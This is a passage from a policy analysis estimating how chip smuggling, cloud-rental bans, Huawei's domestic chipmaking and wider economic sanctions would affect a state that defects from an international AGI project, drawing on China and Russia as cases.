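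Consider again the hypothetical defector with one million H100-equivalents and a lost supply of 50,000 a month. Suppose it smuggles nothing for the first six months, while it builds up a network. Its position after one year would depend on how much it could smuggle in the second six months:

- With no smuggling, it has 63% of the compute it would have had, and under the square-root rule its research runs at 79% of the normal pace.
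- At China's average rate for 2024, about 13,000 H100-equivalents a month by Epoch AI's estimate, research runs at 82% of the normal pace.
- At China's average rate for 2025, about 40,000 a month, research runs at 88%.

A mature smuggling trade could therefore undo nearly half of the ban's effect in the first year, while a new one would undo much less. China already has the brokers and front companies needed for smuggling. A member of a joint project that had been able to buy chips legally would probably have to create them, and doing so before defecting would risk revealing its plan.

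More enforcement should eventually reduce smuggling. Known smuggling is concentrated in two cases, so closing a single large route may matter a lot. But large operations are easier to notice, so the undetected part of the trade may be more scattered. Each new ban also raises the reward for smuggling. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, and thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may reduce smuggling. For a short breakout, the most likely outcome is probably a few months with few smuggled chips, followed by a moderate flow.

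### How Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy

Until November 2026, American export rules covered where a chip went and who received it, but mostly not who used it over the internet. Chinese companies could not avoid the sales ban by opening a foreign office, because the licence requirement has covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China since November 2023. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026 (CM Trade Law, 2026). But those subsidiaries could legally rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Japanese company. This was legal even when the data centre was in the United States, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

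In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. Tan finds less evidence of Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, perhaps because American agencies could watch them more easily there.

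Chinese companies can rent compute abroad without a fast connection to China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and planned to take the trained models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware adds that their company's Singapore subsidiary had signed the earlier rental agreement. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian operator asked the customer to register a company in Malaysia. Closing the data centre after a trained model has reached China would not stop the company from using it.

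Nobody has published a reliable total for China's rented compute, but King (2026) sets wide limits on it in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Companies around the world bought about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services reduces this to 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent. This is the upper limit for China, but its total is very unlikely to come close because customers everywhere else rent these chips too.

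King's lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents rented abroad is based on reported deals. King thinks the real number is probably close to that, and ChinaTalk's estimate is somewhat higher, at about a million. China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, so it would lose 27–36% of its compute if every foreign rental ended at once. Under the square-root rule, its research would slow to 80–85% of its former pace. Development of the best Chinese models might slow more, since Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained theirs mainly on chips rented in Southeast Asia, according to Tan.

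### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November.

According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so they can no longer avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore.

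The threshold for "significant" uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Tencent's deal in Japan was roughly 50 times that size, and INF Tech's was over seven times. But even 760 H100s, running continuously, could do the final training of V3 in about five months, by DeepSeek's own figures.

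An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large service among several sites, because data centres that share workloads over a network count as one. It also cannot buy chips for other customers and later reassign those chips to Chinese customers without a licence. A customer could still try to rent smaller amounts of compute from unconnected operators. This would be enough to run finished models, but a large training run would be much harder.

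The rule has several exceptions and delays:

- Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive.
- High-bandwidth memory is outside this particular control.
- There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the kind of software that suggests videos or products.

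The rule does not disconnect anyone directly. Under the rule, an existing data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less so to one that already has the chips it needs. The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because sales to companies operating there are not exports. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives had passed by May 2026, would cover them by treating remote access as an export.

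Operators reacted before the 90 days were up. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Operators apparently expect to lose Chinese tenants, but a fall of only 7% suggests they also expect to find others.

### What Moonshot stands to lose

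Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would at least double the time between its major releases, the most concrete forecast of what ending rentals would do. Faisal adds that the company might not release its next major model, Kimi K4, until mid-2027.

Under the square-root rule, this forecast would mean that Moonshot has about three-quarters of its research compute abroad. But the rule may understate how much losing chips slows a company that is preparing a large training run. If the time needed for the run were inversely proportional to the number of chips, losing only half of them would double it.

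The forecast is much weaker evidence about China as a whole. Many Chinese companies own chips at home, and the government could lend some of them to Moonshot, especially if ChinaTalk is right that most of the country's chips are idle at any moment. A state that had defected would have even more reason to do so. When the forecast appeared, existing rental services could still continue, so models due in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence.

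Shortly before the rule, Moonshot was also reportedly seeking Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, which was still legal (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, so it could replace very little of a large foreign cluster.

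Zhipu has adapted in another way. Its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, has roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Zhipu, performs as well as models with 2–3 trillion. If that is accurate, a company short of compute can keep improving its models for a while by making smaller ones work better.

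### How quickly a host can cut off a tenant

A data-centre operator can block a customer's account within minutes, and a government that already has the legal powers could order every operator to do so within days. The American rule is slower because it works through export licences. A coalition could agree on a faster procedure before anyone defected.

Ending rentals abroad is the fastest way for a chip cutoff to reduce a defector's compute. A country in China's position would lose about a third of its compute within days, whereas a ban on new chips would take about 11 months to leave it equally far below the compute it would otherwise have had. The country might also lose unfinished models and data stored on the rented machines, unless it had copied them home.

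Finding the customers who rent compute could take longer than disconnecting them. Tan warns that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread their training across several data centres, and that the US government already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. By disconnecting customers, the hosts would lose income from contracts with years left to run. Southeast Asian governments might resist American control over data centres in their countries, and a host outside the agreement could refuse to act.

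A defector could also prepare by moving its most important work home before it broke the agreement, if it had enough chips there. Tan says Washington can use cloud controls only once, since using them would push China to depend less on American technology. By that reasoning, the November rule may have weakened a threat that would have been more useful in a crisis.

The coalition can't cut off smuggled chips in the same way, because once they arrive they are part of the defector's stock. Only measures that work on chips inside the country, such as location checks, could affect them. The coalition therefore has to stop smuggling mainly before a defection, whereas it can still cut off access to rented chips afterwards.

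A joint project could use this difference by encouraging members to rent compute in each other's territory instead of owning it. A member that left would then lose its rented chips almost immediately, while members that kept the agreement would lose little. Governments that wanted to keep the option of leaving, or that simply distrusted their hosts, would probably insist on owning their chips.

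## Domestic chipmaking: Huawei Ascend and SMIC

A defector that cannot buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips has to make its own, which foreign customs services cannot stop. In China, Huawei designs the leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes their logic dies, which do the calculating. CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other firms package the dies and memory into finished chips, and Huawei joins the chips into large systems and writes their software. A shortage at any step limits total output.

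### Lithography and yield

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits. SMIC has only older deep-ultraviolet machines, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and China probably won't have its own EUV machines until after 2030, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage for the rest of the decade.

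SMIC's other problem is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI applies this to a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working, and that is close to the largest size a factory can print.

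The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so shrinking the die would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The defect rate is an assumption, and SMIC's real yield could be quite different.

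The smaller dies also make the 950 slower than the 910C. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascends. Epoch AI's compatible explanation is that Huawei could use large dies while it had them from TSMC, but had to use smaller ones because of SMIC's yields.

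### Memory and packaging

Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects this to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and other Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba want it too. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so a memory line that opened on the day of a ban would add no chips for that long.

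Huawei has designed its 2026 chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 950PR probably uses slower, more ordinary memory, which CXMT can already make in volume. The chip suits the first stage of running a model, when the model processes the user's prompt and does a lot of calculation on each piece of data. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for training and generating answers.

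China is stronger in packaging, because Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades. Huawei hopes to use this strength to make up for its coarser printing by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip is the first to use the technique and has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint than its predecessor. But heat and defects are much harder to manage in an AI chip, which is larger and draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei plans no stacked Ascend before 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack finer transistors two years earlier.

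Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one of these tools, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies may be buying while they can. A coalition that wanted to slow China's chip industry after 2030 would have to restrict these tools well before then.

### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

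In September 2025, Huawei published its plans through 2028. The table's Ascend specifications come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the Nvidia specifications come from Epoch AI. Speed is the maximum at 4-bit precision, in quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Availability | Speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
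| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | On sale before 2026 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The 960 counts as 1 H100-equivalent and the 970 as 2. The older 910C counts as 0.8 on paper, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of an H100's performance from it.

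McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about five to seven times. These forecasts may underestimate Huawei. McGuire expected the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that one version is now due in the first quarter. If that version reaches its planned speed, Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast. Nvidia's next upgrade, the Rubin Ultra, has reportedly been delayed to 2028.

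The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller than the gap in computing speed, and bandwidth often matters more for running a trained model. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. This is one reason Chinese chips are a poorer substitute for training than for serving users.

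### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei says it wants to meet China's demand with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", which in practice means connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in one rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link 8,192 chips.

These numbers aren't directly comparable. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network like that for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but distant ones share links that may be congested. The system works well if software can keep most traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how often it can.

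The approach also uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis found that the CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system but draws roughly four times the power, so each calculation takes more than twice the electricity. China can probably supply the extra electricity, since it has plenty of power. A more serious problem is that Huawei's method, while saving on advanced machinery, uses more wafers and memory, the two things China is shortest of. By SemiAnalysis's figures, which the AI Futures Project cites, Huawei needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area for the same performance, even with Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory.

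Huawei may already be running into this limit. According to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Ascend 960 system Huawei presented in September links 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. Experts blamed limited production capacity and HBM. At the same event, Huawei said its largest clusters could support a million processors, which would be two-thirds of the Ascends Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

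### How many chips Huawei makes

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). McGuire and Epoch AI give the most detailed estimates for later years. The table shows the number of chips, with H100-equivalents in brackets. For McGuire's figures, a 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
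| McGuire, median | 400,000 (320,000) | 1 million (650,000) | 2 million (1 million) |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 (640,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) | 4 million (2 million) |
| Epoch AI, memory from all sources | 800,000 (at most 640,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) | No figure |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | No figure | 240,000 (120,000) | Probably a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents |

The last entry is an interpolation between 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects in 2028. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents.

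Some of the disagreement comes from timing. McGuire wrote in December 2025, before the 950PR was in mass production, and based the median case on the higher public estimates of the time. Epoch AI wrote later and added up the chips that each source of memory could support. Half of the 1.5 million chips in its estimate are 950PRs, which need no HBM.

Reports can also be confusing because some count dies and others count chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 910Cs.

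Estimates of Huawei's production differ most in whether they include chips with foreign memory. Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes about 384,000 H100-equivalents (44%) from chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Without those chips, Huawei would make about 495,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them from 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training.

IFP estimates that a million H200s would equal about four times China's domestic production in 2026, which implies domestic production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, the ratio would be only about 1.1, and with McGuire's median it would be 1.5. SemiAnalysis's forecast of about 300,000 Ascends in 2026 would give a ratio close to IFP's.

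IFP's estimate is probably too low for 2026. It is meant to cover all of China, and Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips. McGuire calculates that if Cambricon made the 300,000 chips it hopes to sell in a year, they would add about 12% to Huawei's high-case computing power for 2025. Huawei also seems to have had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis expected. But once the stockpiles are gone in a complete cutoff, IFP's figure may be more accurate than Epoch AI's total.

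### Replacing a year of lost imports

The hypothetical defector that loses 50,000 H100-equivalents a month would lose 600,000 in a year. China's real imports in 2025 were probably a little smaller, since Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling that year is 480,000 and legal H20s added some more. The time China would need to make 600,000 itself is

months = 12 × (lost imports ÷ yearly output).

With Epoch AI's figure of 880,000, that comes to about eight months. But China was going to make and use those chips anyway, so its total supply would still fall. The last column shows how much of its former supply, domestic and imported together, China would keep after the ban.

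| Output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Months to make 600,000 | Share of former supply left |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, memory from all sources: 880,000 | 8 | 59% |
| McGuire, median: 650,000 | 11 | 52% |
| Epoch AI, all Chinese memory: 495,000 | 15 | 45% |
| IFP: 250,000 | 29 | 29% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only: 120,000 | 60 | 17% |

Domestic output would have to rise 68% in the best case and sixfold in the worst to fully replace the imports. The best case assumes foreign memory keeps arriving, which a serious coalition would try to prevent.

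Smuggling memory would be a particularly cheap way for a defector to get more AI chips. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it can get from Chinese makers, which raises its output from just under one million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, or a little over $4,000 per extra H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 per H100-equivalent for smuggled servers at the price in the Supermicro case. Huawei would still have to pay for the rest of each chip, and SMIC would have to make the extra logic dies. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible, but a tenth as much would still double Huawei's output.

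### Training models on Chinese chips

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reportedly still used old Nvidia H800s for part of V4's training.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025, its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The run reached about 30% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. So a company can train a large model on Chinese hardware, at least if it designed the chips and has a strong incentive to make the effort.

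Most frontier labs still avoid training on domestic chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that labs such as DeepSeek train largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

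The difference is largely due to software. Researchers change their training methods all the time, so they need software that can handle methods its makers did not plan for. The world's leading labs have used Nvidia's CUDA for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. AsiaOne reports that Huawei's AI chip ecosystem has 5,270 monthly active developers, a small number for a company that hopes to replace Nvidia.

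But a defector could benefit from domestic chips without training on them, by using Ascends to run models for the public and moving its Nvidia chips to the AGI project. ChinaTalk estimated that China needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run models, which is less than Huawei could make in a year with Chinese memory alone. Demand has grown a lot since then, so replacing the Nvidia chips would take longer now.

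CANN could also improve faster than Huawei's hardware. If Chinese labs have no alternative to Ascend, they will find the faults in the software and help fix them, and Huawei will learn what frontier models need. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, because the labs still choose Nvidia whenever they can.

### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Sales figures seem to support critics who say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) says the two companies are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* go further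 and expect Chinese chips to reach that share.

However, market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. Beijing reduced Nvidia's share by holding back H200s, and if imports stopped entirely, Chinese companies would have 100% of the market without making any more chips. For a country facing a cutoff, total compute matters more.

Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips is better evidence, because American controls made that pressure easier to justify. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Some of that money now goes to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips and software.

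China's state funding for chipmaking was already growing before Washington restricted any AI chips. The national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Only the 2024 round came after the controls began, and they may have made it larger than it would otherwise have been.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. At the moment, the limit on production seems to have a much stronger effect. Xu has said that Huawei's capacity is too tight to meet demand even inside China, and The Straits Times reports that the company recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Since Huawei already sells everything it can make, it would not produce more next month if a competitor left the market.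 Higher profits can pay for new factories, but those take years to build and still need machines that SMIC cannot buy.

This weakens a common argument that selling American chips to China would slow Huawei down. As long as Huawei is short of capacity, imported H200s would mostly supplement its chips instead of replacing them. The argument is stronger for software, where Huawei most needs demanding users, and would become stronger for hardware once Huawei had spare capacity.

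The claim that controls speed up self-sufficiency is therefore probably right about demand and software but wrong, so far, about manufacturing. McGuire treats Huawei's weakness as proof that the controls work, which is a little too strong, because Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead before 2022 and would probably have stayed ahead for some years without them. But it is hard to see how being able to buy EUV machines would have left SMIC worse off today.

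### When a cutoff would stop hurting

Huawei has set the most optimistic dates for China. In September 2025, it began what The Straits Times calls a three-year campaign to overtake Nvidia, which would end in 2028. It also aims to use LogicFolding to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. If these plans succeed, domestic supply might make a cutoff harmless in about two to five years.

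Supporters of the controls expect China to take longer to become independent in chipmaking. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, roughly four to seven years from the end of 2026, if the United States keeps enforcing its rules poorly. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay independence until 2035–2040, roughly nine to 13 years from the end of 2026. McGuire's forecast goes only to 2027, but he calls it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia by then, since even a hundredfold increase in chip production would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

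Epoch AI also thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In its optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers expand fast enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

But a defector whose rivals have stopped only needs enough compute to reach AGI, and 12 million H100-equivalents would be more than half of all the AI compute in the world in May 2026. In that scenario, a ban on foreign chips would barely hold back an AGI project in China by 2030, even with Huawei still years behind. Epoch AI calls the calculation rough, and it depends on several optimistic assumptions all being true. If Huawei made one million H100-equivalents a year, as Epoch AI expects for 2028, it would need most of two years to make as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

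For a defection in 2027, domestic chipmaking would help much less. China would make around 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, all with Chinese memory, adding a little over a quarter to the 1.8 million it had at home at the end of 2025. Most of the new chips would be better at running models than at training them. A defector without China's long head start could add almost nothing, because building a chip factory alone takes longer than an 18-month breakout would.

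## How fast wider economic sanctions work

A coalition could also ban other trade with a defector, cut off its banks or stop buying its oil and gas. These sanctions can hurt an economy within weeks. But they don't reduce the defector's compute, so they slow an AGI project only if the defector's government runs short of money or decides to give up.

### How often sanctions succeed, and how soon

Three large datasets cover past sanctions, and their success rates differ partly because they define success differently. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer describes one with 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. An episode counts as a success if the sanctioning countries got at least part of what they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. About a third of the episodes qualify. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average, while failed ones lasted 8.5 years.

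The success of sanctions depends heavily on the goal. Since 1970, they have worked in 16 of 35 episodes where the goal was a modest policy change, but in none of the ten where it was to stop a military adventure. Making a defector abandon an AGI project would probably be closer to stopping a military adventure, because the defector expects to gain so much from the project.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, nearly half of them trade disputes. In 567 of the cases, a country threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The average case lasted 2.4 years, and about half ended within one year. These durations don't measure time to success, because a case also ends when the sanctioning country gives up. The success rate is 27% if the target has to give in at least partly and unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises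 to 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are left out.

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of sanctions, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. EXEL Magazine gives the success rate in this database as 30–50%. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, calculates that among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. Part of this difference arises because many sanctions from the 2010s are still in force, so the average for that decade includes only the short ones.

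All of these averages are longer than an 18-month breakout. A defector from a joint project might give in sooner than most targets because it would be a former partner. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded 46% of the time against countries that had been on cordial terms with the sender and 18% against antagonists. They also succeeded more often against democracies (47%) than against autocracies (27%).

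It is less clear whether a large coalition helps. Morgan and colleagues find that sanctions by several countries succeed more often than sanctions by one country (51% against 31% on the strict definition). Hufbauer warns that coalitions often weaken their sanctions to reach agreement, and recommends imposing the full package at once. Agreeing on penalties in advance would avoid some of this bargaining.

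### Why threats work better than sanctions

On the broadest definition, Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes, 262 of which came before anyone imposed sanctions. By these figures, the target gave way or settled in 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat and 37% of those where sanctions were imposed.

Much of this difference comes from selection. A government that would give in under sanctions can avoid the damage by giving in to the threat, so sanctions fall mostly on governments that have already decided to bear them. Felbermayr and colleagues add that unspoken threats may work better still. None of the datasets include those cases, such as a government that never tests a nuclear weapon because it expects sanctions.

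The poor record of imposed sanctions therefore understates how well a published penalty might deter defection. But it is a reasonable guide to what would happen if a country defected anyway, since that country would have known the penalty and accepted it. The success rate for threats is harder to apply to AI, because governments can choose to make threats in disputes where the target has little reason to resist.

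### Russia's chip imports, month by month

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a large coalition suddenly banned exports of chips and many other goods to it. Most of the chips were ordinary ones, the kind used in missiles, radios and cars. *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses Russian customs records to follow the trade through 2022. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) follows it to the end of 2023 for a slightly narrower group of chips.

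| Period | Value of Russia's chip imports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 56% above the average for the previous nine months | Bilousova and colleagues |
| March–April 2022 | 48% below January–February | Bilousova and colleagues |
| May 2022 | Back to the earlier level | Bilousova and colleagues |
| October–December 2022 | 123% above the 2021 average | Bilousova and colleagues |
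| Early to mid-2023 | About $200 million a month, down from almost $300 million in December 2022 | Kossek and Stewart |
| December 2023 | Close to $300 million again | Kossek and Stewart |

The ban roughly halved Russia's chip imports for two months. Russia had probably stockpiled chips beforehand. Its purchases of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021 (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*).

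The ban disrupted some factories almost immediately. Russia's only tank maker, Uralvagonzavod, reportedly stopped work in March 2022 because it lacked parts, mainly bearings. It later began operating around the clock, and Turkey became Russia's largest supplier of bearings.

Russia began getting chips through new routes. Sellers in mainland China and Hong Kong supplied 33% of Russia's chip imports in 2021 and more than 87% by the last quarter of 2022, though about 55% of the chips they sold were made elsewhere. Kossek and Stewart describe small trading companies, many in Hong Kong, that appear soon after the United States sanctions earlier ones. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) studied an unusual rise in European exports of other goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and found that about half of the additional goods never reached those countries.

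By contrast, Russia's trading partners reported chip exports to Russia in 2022 and 2023 at only a third to a half of the level before the invasion. Using similar data, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that total imports of 50 kinds of war-critical goods have been down by more than half for an extended period.

For chips, the Russian customs records are probably more accurate, because countries that help Russia avoid sanctions have good reason not to report it. But the customs values exaggerate the recovery. Kossek and Stewart found that the weight of the chips fell slightly while their value rose, so Russia was paying more for roughly the same amount.

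### What Russia paid

Estimates of the price premium vary a lot. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) studies what other countries charge Russia. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), Korhonen and Simola's institute found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87% from 2021 to 2024, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose 76% in value but fell 13% in quantity, so the price doubled.

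Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what other customers paid for the listed goods, a premium of about 300%. The premium on chips was among the smallest, and the premium across all suppliers and goods stayed below 50% for most of the war. These estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat outliers and mixed products.

A government at war will pay such prices, and so would a defector. But AI servers should be harder to replace than Russia's chips were. A missile can use a common chip that thousands of distributors sell, while an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and comes from a few companies that know most of their large customers. Russia also had a willing supplier outside the coalition, China, and a defector would need a similar partner.

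### Banks act quickly, oil slowly

Financial sanctions work fastest. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, and the rouble lost over a third of its value within two weeks. It had recovered by April, helped by oil income and emergency controls on money leaving the country.

Threats against foreign banks can also close a trade route quickly. In July 2024, a senior American official reportedly warned Indian banks against handling payments for sensitive goods. India's sales of certain electronic parts to Russia, not including chips, then fell from $137 million in August to $7 million in September, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock. But the United States did not authorise sanctions on such banks until December 2023, 22 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A coalition could authorise such sanctions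 in advance and use them against smugglers of AI chips.

Energy sanctions took much longer. The European Union's ban on Russian seaborne crude oil began in December 2022, more than nine months after the invasion. BOFIT's *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022) estimates that the value of Russia's exports rose in the spring of 2022, because prices were high, the import bans had transition periods of several months, and Russia found new buyers in Asia. By early 2023, China and India were taking about 75% of Russia's crude exports, up from 26% in 2021.

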